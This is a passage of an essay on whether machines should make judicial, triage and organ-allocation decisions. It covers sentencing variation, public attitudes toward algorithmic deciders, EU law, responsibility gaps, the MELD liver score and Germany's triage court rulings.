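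Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein analysed these results in *Noise* (2021), a book about unwanted variation in judgement. The average sentence across the cases was seven years. Sentences for the same case had a standard deviation of about 3.4 years, so two judges picked at random would differ by about 3.8 years on average. Roughly half of the variance came from some judges being harsher than others overall. The rest came from individual judges being harsh or lenient about particular cases, which is harder for a defendant's lawyer to predict.

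Sentences in real cases also vary between judges, though perhaps less than when judges read only a summary and don't hear from lawyers. Crystal Yang (2014) studied nearly 400,000 federal defendants. While sentencing guidelines were binding, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave a defendant 2.8 months more than an average judge would have. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005 and then strengthened judges' discretion, the difference grew to 5.9 months. Asylum decisions vary even more. Tasioulas repeats an example from *Noise* in which one American judge admitted 5 per cent of asylum seekers and another admitted 88 per cent.

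Judges may also respond to things the law treats as irrelevant. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) gave 32 federal judges an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal, and varied the precedent and the defendant's personal characteristics. The precedent made no detectable difference, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, although the size of this effect is uncertain with so few judges. Some people would call the judges' response mercy, and others favouritism. When Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave the same materials to the language model GPT-4o, its decisions followed the precedent and did not depend on how sympathetic the defendant was.

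A man who gets fifteen years when most judges would have given him about one year can say that the law has treated him as less than an equal. His sentence was open in every sense that matters to him until the judge spoke, and that openness harmed him. Budd could have made the same complaint about being tried on Vere's ship rather than Winch's.

### Permissible differences, guidelines and panels

Tasioulas replies that some of this variation may be reasonable disagreement. If several values are at stake and no single decision is best, two judges can differ without either being wrong. He criticises Kahneman and his co-authors for treating bail as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, which leaves out how serious the charge is and who depends on the accused. The Virginia judges' leniency to the young looks like a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but courts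 have long thought that young people are less to blame for what they do.

This reply can justify a difference between two years and three, but not between one year and fifteen. Even a defendant sentenced at the top of the permissible range may ask why his sentence should depend on which judge was available that day. Tasioulas accepts that courts have to balance judges' freedom against treating like cases alike, and that there may be no best way to do it.

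A second reply is that courts can become more consistent without machines. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) found that federal sentencing guidelines reduced the expected difference between two typical judges from 4.9 months to 3.9. Courts could also average the sentences that several judges chose independently. With three judges, the standard deviation of 3.4 years would fall to 3.4 / √3, or about two years. However, the average might be a sentence that none of the three thought right, and it would be hard to say who was morally responsible for it. Guidelines are rules set in advance, so they leave the judge fewer choices. Greater consistency therefore requires giving up some openness, even if every judge is human.

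A machine's consistency also depends on which cases it treats as the same. Two men may each have twelve arrests, one because he committed many crimes and the other partly because police patrol his street every night. A program given only the number of arrests would treat them identically. A program that is too harsh is also too harsh to everyone, so there are no lighter sentences from other judges to reveal the mistake. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein do not propose replacing judges with programs, though Tasioulas says this is largely because they expect the public to resist it.

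### How people judge human and machine deciders

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested that resistance in nine studies, reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Participants preferred that people make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. The belief that machines can't fully think or feel statistically explained part of this aversion. The aversion persisted when the decisions turned out well. Limiting the machine to advice, or describing it as more expert or more able to feel, showed some promise in reducing the aversion, but it was hard to remove.

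*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which participants read about legal proceedings and rated how fair they were. The proceedings differed in whether the judge was human or artificial, whether the person involved got a hearing and whether the decision was easy to interpret. Participants thought human judges were fairer, but a hearing and an interpretable decision narrowed the gap. In some conditions, an artificial judge that offered both seemed no less fair than a human judge.

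Their evidence about what causes the gap is awkward for Susienka. The gap seemed to depend more on doubts about the machine's accuracy and thoroughness than on doubts about whether it understood the person's point of view. If that is right, much of the gap could disappear as machines improve. The participants were imagining a court, though, and people whose own liberty was at stake might care more about being understood.

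Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with 1,822 people, who recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster but trusted a human judge more. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low when the case was emotionally complex. In a 2025 experiment with 1,800 Americans, Anna Fine, Emily Berthelot and Shawn Marsh found that people saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who relied on AI.

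Two experiments by Johanna Jauernig, Matthias Uhl and Gari Walkowitz (2022) bear directly on step 3. They offered participants real money and asked whether a human or an algorithm should make a moral decision. In the first, people preferred a human with discretion to an algorithm that strictly applied fairness principles chosen by humans. The second separated the human from the discretion, and its results suggested that people valued the freedom to depart from the principles rather than a human decider as such. This is the best experimental evidence that people care about an open choice, and it doesn't depend on the algorithm being opaque.

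### From a preference to a right

Unlike a right, a preference doesn't by itself give other people duties. Many defendants would prefer a judge from their own neighbourhood, for example, but courts have no duty to provide one. Tasioulas lists three duties that a right to a human decision might create: to let people opt out of automated decisions, to let them appeal to a person, or to stop automating certain decisions whatever people want.

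Preferences also depend on how a machine is presented, and they may change as people get used to it. Most participants in these experiments are not facing prison, so the preferences of offenders who worked with the psychologist Mandeep Dhami are more relevant. Tasioulas quotes her report that they still preferred a human judge, even though they knew the human might make more errors, because they wanted "that human touch". He thinks they may have sensed something of value, the respect involved in being judged by someone who can answer for the decision. This is plausible, but then the value of that respect would have to justify the right to a human decision, and a defendant who didn't want a human judge might have that right too.

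The preference for discretion is even harder to turn into a right. The judge who gave fifteen years in the 1981 study was using discretion, though people who favour it may imagine a judge who departs from the rules to help them. A defendant could reasonably want a judge who may go below the usual sentence but not above it. A program could set the maximum sentence and a person could decide whether to reduce it, which would limit the harm from discretion while keeping some room for mercy. But defendants with merciful judges would still fare better than others.

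Courts have a practical reason to take public opinion seriously, because people are more willing to obey a legal system they think is fair. This is an argument about consequences, and it would lose its force if the public came to trust machines.

### What European law guarantees

The European Union has had a limited right of this kind in force since 2018. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When the exception is based on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision.

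The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule easily by having an employee approve whatever the program recommended. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only supplied the score and the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract, the court added that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of how a system actually used their data. Unlike Northpointe in Wisconsin, a company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

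Neither judgment covers sentencing directly, because a separate directive governs data in criminal justice. Article 11 of that directive forbids solely automated decisions that seriously affect someone, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, at least a right to human intervention. On its own, the article would let a parliament automate some sentences if defendants could ask for a person to intervene, but the right to an independent court might prevent this.

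The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies programs that help judges to interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk and requires human oversight of them, but these duties have not yet taken effect. Its preamble says that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A preamble guides how courts read a law but doesn't create a right. The Act already bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, but it exempts programs that support a human assessment based on facts about actual criminal activity.

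A defendant in Loomis's position would probably gain little from these rules. His judge could cite the crime and the criminal record as independent reasons for the sentence, so the decision would not be solely automated. If a court applied the SCHUFA test to sentencing, it would have to determine how strongly the judge had drawn on the score, and its best evidence might again be the judge's own account.

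## The last ventilator and whether machines should take over tragic choices

A judge can consider what the defendant did, but a doctor with two patients and one ventilator may have no proper basis for choosing between them. Suppose Ines and Omar reach an intensive care unit within minutes of each other, and the hospital has one ventilator left. They are the same age, and each will die within hours without the ventilator but has an even chance of surviving with it. The doctor has a duty to treat each of them, and treating one doesn't cancel her duty to the other. No fact about Ines or Omar seems to make either the right one to save.

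New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines rank patients by how well their organs are working and use a lottery when several rank equally. They also give the choice to a triage officer or committee instead of the doctor at the bedside. Under these rules she would already be handing her decision partly to colleagues and partly to chance, so a defender of step 5 has to explain what more she would lose by handing it to a machine.

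### Three ways of coping

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the legal scholar Danaher (2022) argues that people should sometimes let machines make tragic choices, even if nobody is then responsible for the result. He calls a choice tragic if it involves competing obligations or values that no decision can reconcile, and he treats ventilator triage as perhaps the clearest example.

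He gives two reasons for thinking that tragic choices are common. Values such as freedom and security don't seem to be measurable on a single scale, and each person is unique, so a doctor can't make up for failing Omar by doing more for Ines. He also borrows a comparison from Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. A man who wants two holidays and can take only one may go on wanting the other, whereas a man who believes he married on a Friday gives up that belief entirely when a calendar shows it was a Saturday.

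Danaher doesn't need step 1, because he thinks it may be enough that people are unsure which value comes first. This makes his argument easier to accept but also extends it to cases that have a right answer. If the doctor was unsure about such a case and got it wrong, it is less obvious that nobody should be held responsible.

He describes three ways of coping. The first is illusion, in which the doctor tells herself that Omar would have died anyway. This spares her distress and lets her keep treating other patients, but the belief is false and may stop working when the same thing happens the next night.

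The second is delegation. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly can ask an arbitrator to do the moral reasoning for them. This relieves them of the burden but may shift it to someone else. For example, the people who review violent and abusive posts for Facebook do so to spare everyone else from seeing them, and many find the work traumatic. People who always delegate may also lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

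The third is taking responsibility. The doctor makes the choice, admits that it was tragic and lives with it. Philosophers usually admire this most, and Danaher agrees that it develops moral character. But people are quick to blame. Omar's family may hold the doctor responsible for his death even though she could not have saved both patients, and she may blame herself just as unfairly.

### Where the idea of a responsibility gap comes from

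If a lift falls because its maker used a weak cable, we blame the maker, who controlled how the lift was built. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn. Once a machine has changed its behaviour through experience, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it seems unfair to blame them. Blaming the machine makes no sense either. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

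Sparrow, who invented the story of Adam and the ethics app, applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmer can say that the weapon was designed to choose for itself, and the commander can say that he didn't control its choice of targets. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone we can fairly hold responsible for each death, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

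Most writers agree that such gaps are a defect, though they disagree about how often they occur. Danaher cites a European Commission report that lists five. After a machine causes harm, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame and nobody to pay compensation. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent the harm and nobody who learns to take responsibility for what machines do. Some philosophers try to close the gaps by comparing the user of a machine with the owner of a trained dog, who can be responsible for a bite she did not order. Daniel Tigard denies that the gaps exist. He argues that if we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible, and if we can't, there was never anyone to blame.

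### A gap that might be welcome

Danaher thinks a responsibility gap can be an advantage when the choice is tragic. Delegating the choice to a committee moves the distress to its members, but a machine feels none. The hospital could therefore have the benefits of delegation with less distress, provided nobody then traces the choice back to a person and blames her for it. He wants the doctor to be able to say "this choice is not mine to make" beforehand, as well as "don't blame me" afterwards.

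He limits his argument to tragic choices. He thinks people should delegate these only to a reliable system that takes account of the competing values, and should still make enough moral decisions themselves to stay in practice. If machines ever came to suffer from such choices, his argument would no longer apply to them.

The requirement of reliability is hard to apply to Ines and Omar. If neither is the right one to save, a machine can't reliably find the right one. It can only reliably establish that they are tied and ignore irrelevant facts, such as their income. Even this is difficult. Robert Raschke and colleagues (2021) tested the SOFA score, which measures how well a patient's organs are working and which many triage plans used, on 675 patients with Covid-19 who needed ventilators. In a random pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the score would give the one who died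 the worse rating about 59 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and the patients' ages alone were a better predictor than the score.

A lottery would also spare the doctor the choice, without any sophisticated machine. Danaher accepts this for finely balanced cases, but thinks machines are more useful when there is a lot to weigh, such as how a health service should divide its budget among hospitals. This reply weakens his argument. It is reasonable to blame nobody for the outcome of a true tie, but a coin is enough to settle one. A machine might help divide the budget, but somebody has to decide how much a year of life counts against relief from pain, and a patient who loses her clinic can fairly ask that person to defend the decision.

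Another objection is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore, because programmers have to state exactly how to balance the values. Suppose a score sorts patients into those with an 80 per cent chance of surviving on a ventilator and those with a 20 per cent chance, and is equally accurate for disabled and non-disabled people. Of 100 non-disabled patients, 50 get a high score and 50 a low one, so 40 of the first group and 10 of the second would survive on a ventilator. Of 100 disabled patients, 20 get a high score and 80 a low one, so 16 in each group would survive. Although the score is equally accurate for both populations, it is low for 20 per cent of the non-disabled patients who could survive (10 of 50) and half of the disabled patients who could (16 of 32). A doctor using her own judgement might make the same trade-off without noticing.

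Danaher answers that designers can sometimes leave the trade-off hidden, since the weighting in many learning systems can't be seen. That would keep the burden low, but it conflicts with his requirement of reliability, because a hospital can't be confident that its system weighs disability properly without knowing how the system weighs it.

### Someone still chooses the machine

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people can't get rid of responsibility by delegating. If a hospital's managers let a program divide its budget, he thinks they are just as responsible for a bad division as if they had made it themselves, because they still chose how to settle the matter.

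Danaher makes three replies. First, a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice itself could not be, as when the farmers go to their arbitrator. Second, people who understand how tragic these choices are should be slow to blame anyone for delegating them. Third, if nobody should have been blamed for the original choice, delegating it removes no responsibility.

The last reply conflates blame with other kinds of responsibility. Omar's family might agree that the doctor deserves no blame and still expect her to explain what happened, check that she made no mistake, and ask the hospital to buy more ventilators. She can do all of this without feeling guilty. The managers who bought a triage program would have similar duties. Danaher's proposed insurance fund for unexpected harm would cover compensation but not these other duties. His argument is therefore a much stronger case against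 blame than for having nobody responsible.

It could also give dishonest people an excuse. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's responsibility by handing a decision to something else. A hospital that cut its stock of ventilators to save money could say that a program, faced with a tragic choice, had turned Omar away. Danaher replies that institutions should debate openly, before delegating, whether a choice is really tragic. That would help, but the choice between Ines and Omar really is tragic, and the hospital would still need to explain why it had only one ventilator.

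### An answer for the family

Susienka would say that the doctor owes Omar a judgement that a person makes and stands behind. Omar's sister might ask why he died and Ines didn't. If the two were tied, nobody could honestly give her a reason for preferring Ines. The doctor can describe the shortage, say how she chose and show that she knows what the family has lost. A hospital official could do the same after a machine had chosen, but would not be the person who made the choice.

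People don't always explain these decisions honestly either. In 2020 Robert Truog, Christine Mitchell and George Daley argued for triage committees in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They warned that doctors might try to comfort a family by saying a ventilator would have been futile, and suggested that committee members, who had not treated the patient, could explain the decision more accurately.

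In a 2022 article, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener assumes that some machines create responsibility gaps and asks whether a person can close one by choosing to. He rejects the idea that a commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. But he thinks people can make themselves answerable for harm that a machine causes, even after the event, much as they can give consent by saying so.

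This fits the careful driver whose car killed the boy on the sled, since people would expect him to go to the parents. Likewise, a hospital director could promise Omar's sister to answer for what the triage program did, even though the director didn't control it. If the director only reads out a statement prepared by lawyers, the sister may feel that nobody has answered for it. But if the director investigates, explains and changes what needs changing, the sister's only remaining complaint seems to be that no person looked at Omar and decided. The argument from dignity has to support that complaint.

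### Practice in moral judgement

One worry about doctors losing practice is that their skills will fade, and there is some evidence that this can happen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop, and spotting a growth is quite different from deciding whom to treat.

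Few doctors have to choose between two patients for a last ventilator, so a machine that took over only those choices would barely change their daily work. They would still break bad news, decide when treatment has become cruel and settle disputes within families. The worry is more serious if hospitals begin with ventilators and then use programs for these decisions too. Danaher accepts that this could happen and recommends limits, but leaves them to be worked out case by case.

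### What distresses clinicians

Danaher's argument depends partly on how much these choices hurt the people who make them. In a 2021 British Medical Association survey, about 78 per cent of the doctors who responded said that "moral distress" matched their experience at work. Doctors who had felt such distress may have been more likely to respond.

The American philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984 for nurses who know what they ought to do but whose institution prevents them from doing it. He distinguished this from facing a dilemma, but later researchers have used the term more broadly, including for the pain of a dilemma. A nurse who can't wash her patients because she has too many of them suffers moral distress in Jameton's sense, and no triage program would help her.

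Surveys from the pandemic suggest that much of the distress was of this kind. Moniek Donkers and colleagues (2021) questioned intensive care staff across the Netherlands, and every professional group ranked inadequate emotional support for patients and families as the worst cause of distress. Catherine Butler and colleagues (2020) interviewed 61 American clinicians whose hospitals had prepared formal plans for allocating ventilators. Most of the shortages they described, such as too few nurses or shortened dialysis treatments, fell outside those plans, so the clinicians had to improvise. It was often unclear whether they were rationing care.

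Most of the staff in these studies never had to choose between patients, so the studies can't show that the choice is painless or how much a machine would have helped those who made it.

Research on parents is better evidence for Danaher's view. Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar (2009) compared French and American parents whose newborns had died after the withdrawal of life support. The American parents, who had made the decision themselves, reported more guilt and doubt than the French parents, whose doctors had made it. In experiments with imagined cases, people also felt worse when they had to choose than when a doctor made the same choice for them, apparently because they saw themselves as the cause of the death.

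But the participants in those experiments didn't want to give up the choice, even though making it felt worse. They may have misjudged what would be good for them, or they may have thought that parents should make such a decision however much it hurts. The second explanation fits the idea that making a decision can be part of someone's dignity. It applies less well to the doctor, because neither Ines nor Omar is her child. The French parents handed the choice to a person, so we don't know whether a program would have relieved them as much.

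### Two patients and one liver

In one area, hospitals have let a formula rank patients for years. Since 2002 the American transplant network has used a score called MELD to decide who is offered a donated liver. It estimates how likely a patient is to die within about three months without a transplant. The network introduced the current version, MELD 3.0, in July 2023:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln *B* + 0.82 (137 − *N*) − 0.24 (137 − *N*) ln *B* + 9.09 ln *I* + 11.14 ln *C* + 1.85 (3.5 − *A*) − 1.83 (3.5 − *A*) ln *C* + 6

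Here ln is the natural logarithm. *B* is bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver removes, and *C* is creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. *N* is sodium, *I* measures how slowly the blood clots, and *A* is albumin, a protein that the liver makes. The formula limits extreme values, and the network rounds the result to a whole number between 6 and 40.

Suppose Helen and Martin have the same blood group, attend the same hospital and are both waiting for a liver.

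| | Helen's result | Points | Martin's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | 1.33 | Male | 0 |
| Bilirubin (mg/dL) | 4.0 | 6.32 | 3.0 | 5.01 |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 131 | 4.92 | 135 | 1.64 |
| Sodium and bilirubin together | | −2.00 | | −0.53 |
| Clotting (INR) | 1.8 | 5.34 | 1.5 | 3.69 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.2 | 2.03 | 2.0 | 7.72 |
| Albumin (g/dL) | 2.8 | 1.30 | 3.0 | 0.92 |
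| Albumin and creatinine together | | −0.23 | | −0.63 |
| Constant | | 6.00 | | 6.00 |
| **Score** | | **25** | | **24** |

Helen is ahead by one point, so the next suitable liver will go to her first, although the difference in their risk is small and nobody has compared their lives or met them both. Without the 1.33 points for being a woman, she would have scored 23.7, which rounds to 24, and the two would have tied. Those points were added because earlier versions of the score made women look healthier than they were. Women usually have less muscle, and therefore less creatinine, than men whose kidneys work equally well.

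This deterministic ranking can decide who lives, yet few people call it an insult to dignity. One reason may be that, until 2002, the ranking depended partly on doctors' judgement of a patient's symptoms and on whether the patient was in intensive care. In 2003 three Chicago hospitals settled allegations that they had put patients in intensive care to move them up the list. Patients who lost their place because of such a decision had little reason to value the doctor's freedom to make it.

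The score also measures need rather than worth. Martin can check each number, and he knows that anyone with his results would get the same score. If his creatinine rose to 2.5 by next week, he would score 26 and overtake Helen. So the outcome is still open in the sense that neither can tell who will get the next liver, even though the formula leaves no choice about who is ahead today.

People still make important decisions around the formula. Doctors decide whether to put someone on the list, a review board can grant extra points to patients whose illness the blood tests don't capture, and a surgeon can refuse a particular liver for her patient. A defender of step 5 could say that the ranking is acceptable only because of these human decisions. That may be partly right, but nobody making them compares Helen with Martin and chooses between them. If dignity required a person to make that choice,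 the current system would violate it thousands of times a year.

Acceptance is not unconditional either. In 2012 investigators found that doctors in Göttingen and other German cities had falsified patients' data to raise their MELD scores. Organ donation in Germany, which had already begun to decline, fell further. In Britain, a score introduced in 2018 ranks patients by how much longer they would live with a transplant, counting only the first five years. Doctors and patients complained that young adults had little chance of reaching the top, because most of the extra years a 25-year-old would gain come after the first five. In the United States, the complaint was that people had departed from the ranking, after *The New York Times* reported in February 2025 that officials had skipped patients on the waiting lists for nearly one in five transplants the year before.

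In all three cases, the critics wanted an honest or fairer ranking, and hardly anyone asked for a doctor to choose freely between patients. Widespread acceptance doesn't prove that a practice respects dignity, because people can get used to bad practices. But someone who thinks that every life-and-death allocation needs an open human choice must also condemn liver allocation, or explain why a ventilator is different. One difference is that a committee can refine a liver score over twenty years, while a hospital facing a new disease may have only a poor score such as SOFA. That is a reason to distrust the score, but it would no longer apply if the score improved.

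### How patients see the two kinds of decider

Paul Formosa and colleagues (2022) asked directly about dignity. Participants read about a patient and imagined being in that position. Either a human or an AI made a diagnosis or allocated medical resources, and the result was good or bad for the patient. Overall, participants preferred human deciders and saw AI as dehumanising. In diagnosis, how respectfully they felt treated depended more on who decided, while in allocation it depended more on whether they got what they needed.

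This is surprising if dignity matters most where lives are at stake and resources are short. One explanation is that a diagnosis usually involves a conversation about the patient's own body, whereas people expect an allocation to follow rules. Another is that people who lose out feel badly treated whoever decides, so their ratings may express disappointment more than a judgement about dignity.

Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019) found a similar concern in medical decisions. People resisted medical AI partly because they thought it would overlook what was unusual about them, and they resisted it less when the care was described as tailored to them. A service that promises to rank everyone by the same formula can't describe its decisions that way.

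Max Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues (2023) found more support for machines when they surveyed 172 people in the United Kingdom about allocating livers. Of these, 69 per cent found it acceptable to use AI. Respondents cared more about accuracy, impartiality and consistency than about empathy or being able to interpret the decision, though they also worried about dehumanised care and missed nuances. Most thought that gender should play no part. They might therefore object to Helen's 1.33 points, at least until someone explained them, because a fair formula can look unfair to the people it ranks.

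No participant's chance of getting an organ or a ventilator depended on these studies, and the British survey was a small pilot. Still, the results count against a simple version of the claim about the dignity of the person affected by the decision. People do see something dehumanising in a machine's decision, but when a treatment is scarce, they seem to care more about being treated fairly and about getting the treatment.

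### The German triage rulings

During the pandemic, people with severe disabilities complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that doctors might pass them over if intensive care ran short. On 16 December 2021, the court held that parliament had failed in its duty to protect them (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2021).

The main guidance came from an association of intensive care doctors and wasn't binding. The court feared that doctors could mistake a disability for a poor chance of recovery, for instance by using a frailty scale on which someone who needs daily help scores as frail. But it did not object to scales in general, because they can speed up urgent decisions and help doctors treat patients equally. It held that doctors may consider only a patient's chance of surviving the current illness, not how long she would live afterwards, because considering that would put many disabled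 people at a disadvantage.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht repeated from its 2006 airliner judgment that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, but added that parliament may still set criteria for scarce treatment. It reasoned that judging whether a treatment will work is different from judging what a life is worth. The distinction is sound, though it will not console everyone. If Ines had a 55 per cent chance and Omar 50, the criterion would give her the ventilator and leave him without one because of a difference that no doctor could reliably detect.

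These complainants saw the openness of a human decision as the danger. They wanted the law to give doctors less discretion, because doctors might be influenced by prejudices they didn't know they had. At the same time, the court said that the doctors treating the patient have final responsibility for medical judgements.

Parliament responded in December 2022 with § 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025) explains that allocation could depend only on a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and that doctors could not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Two doctors with experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third joined them and the majority decided. Ines and Omar have equal chances, so no number of doctors could choose between them by this criterion.

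Fourteen doctors challenged the law together with the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, according to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, Germany's disability council. In an order of 23 September 2025, the court declared § 5c void. It held that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. Parliament can legislate to contain or prevent infectious diseases, but a rule for sharing out ventilators does neither. Two of the eight judges dissented.

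In its order, the court describes doctors' freedom broadly, saying that they are free from professional instructions and have discretion over whether and how to treat a patient (quoted in Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig*, 2026, a case note for law students). *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the regional medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, welcomed the result and claimed that a law can never regulate triage, because each case needs its own carefully weighed decision.

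The court didn't examine whether the content of § 5c was constitutional, because it had already found that the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it. It said that the sixteen German states could pass similar rules. The doctors also claimed that the law violated their freedom of conscience. The court rejected this claim because they had referred only to their work in general, not to particular treatment decisions, so it didn't decide whether a doctor's conscience could ever override such a rule.

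The duty to protect disabled patients remains. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for people with disabilities called on the states to agree on uniform rules at once. A contributor to the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2025) complained that the court had first blamed parliament for failing to legislate and then, four years later, ruled that parliament had no power to do so. After the first ruling, Dederer's *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage* (2021) had argued that the constitution requires a general triage law, at least for a pandemic.

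The 2025 order gives some legal support to people who want doctors to decide, but it bases that support on doctors' freedom to practise their profession, not on dignity. A law can restrict that freedom for good reasons, if the right parliament passes it. The freedom protects doctors against instructions from the state, so it isn't clear that a program a doctor chose to consult would infringe it. A state law that required doctors to follow a program's ranking would restrict their freedom, but so did § 5c, which involved no machine.
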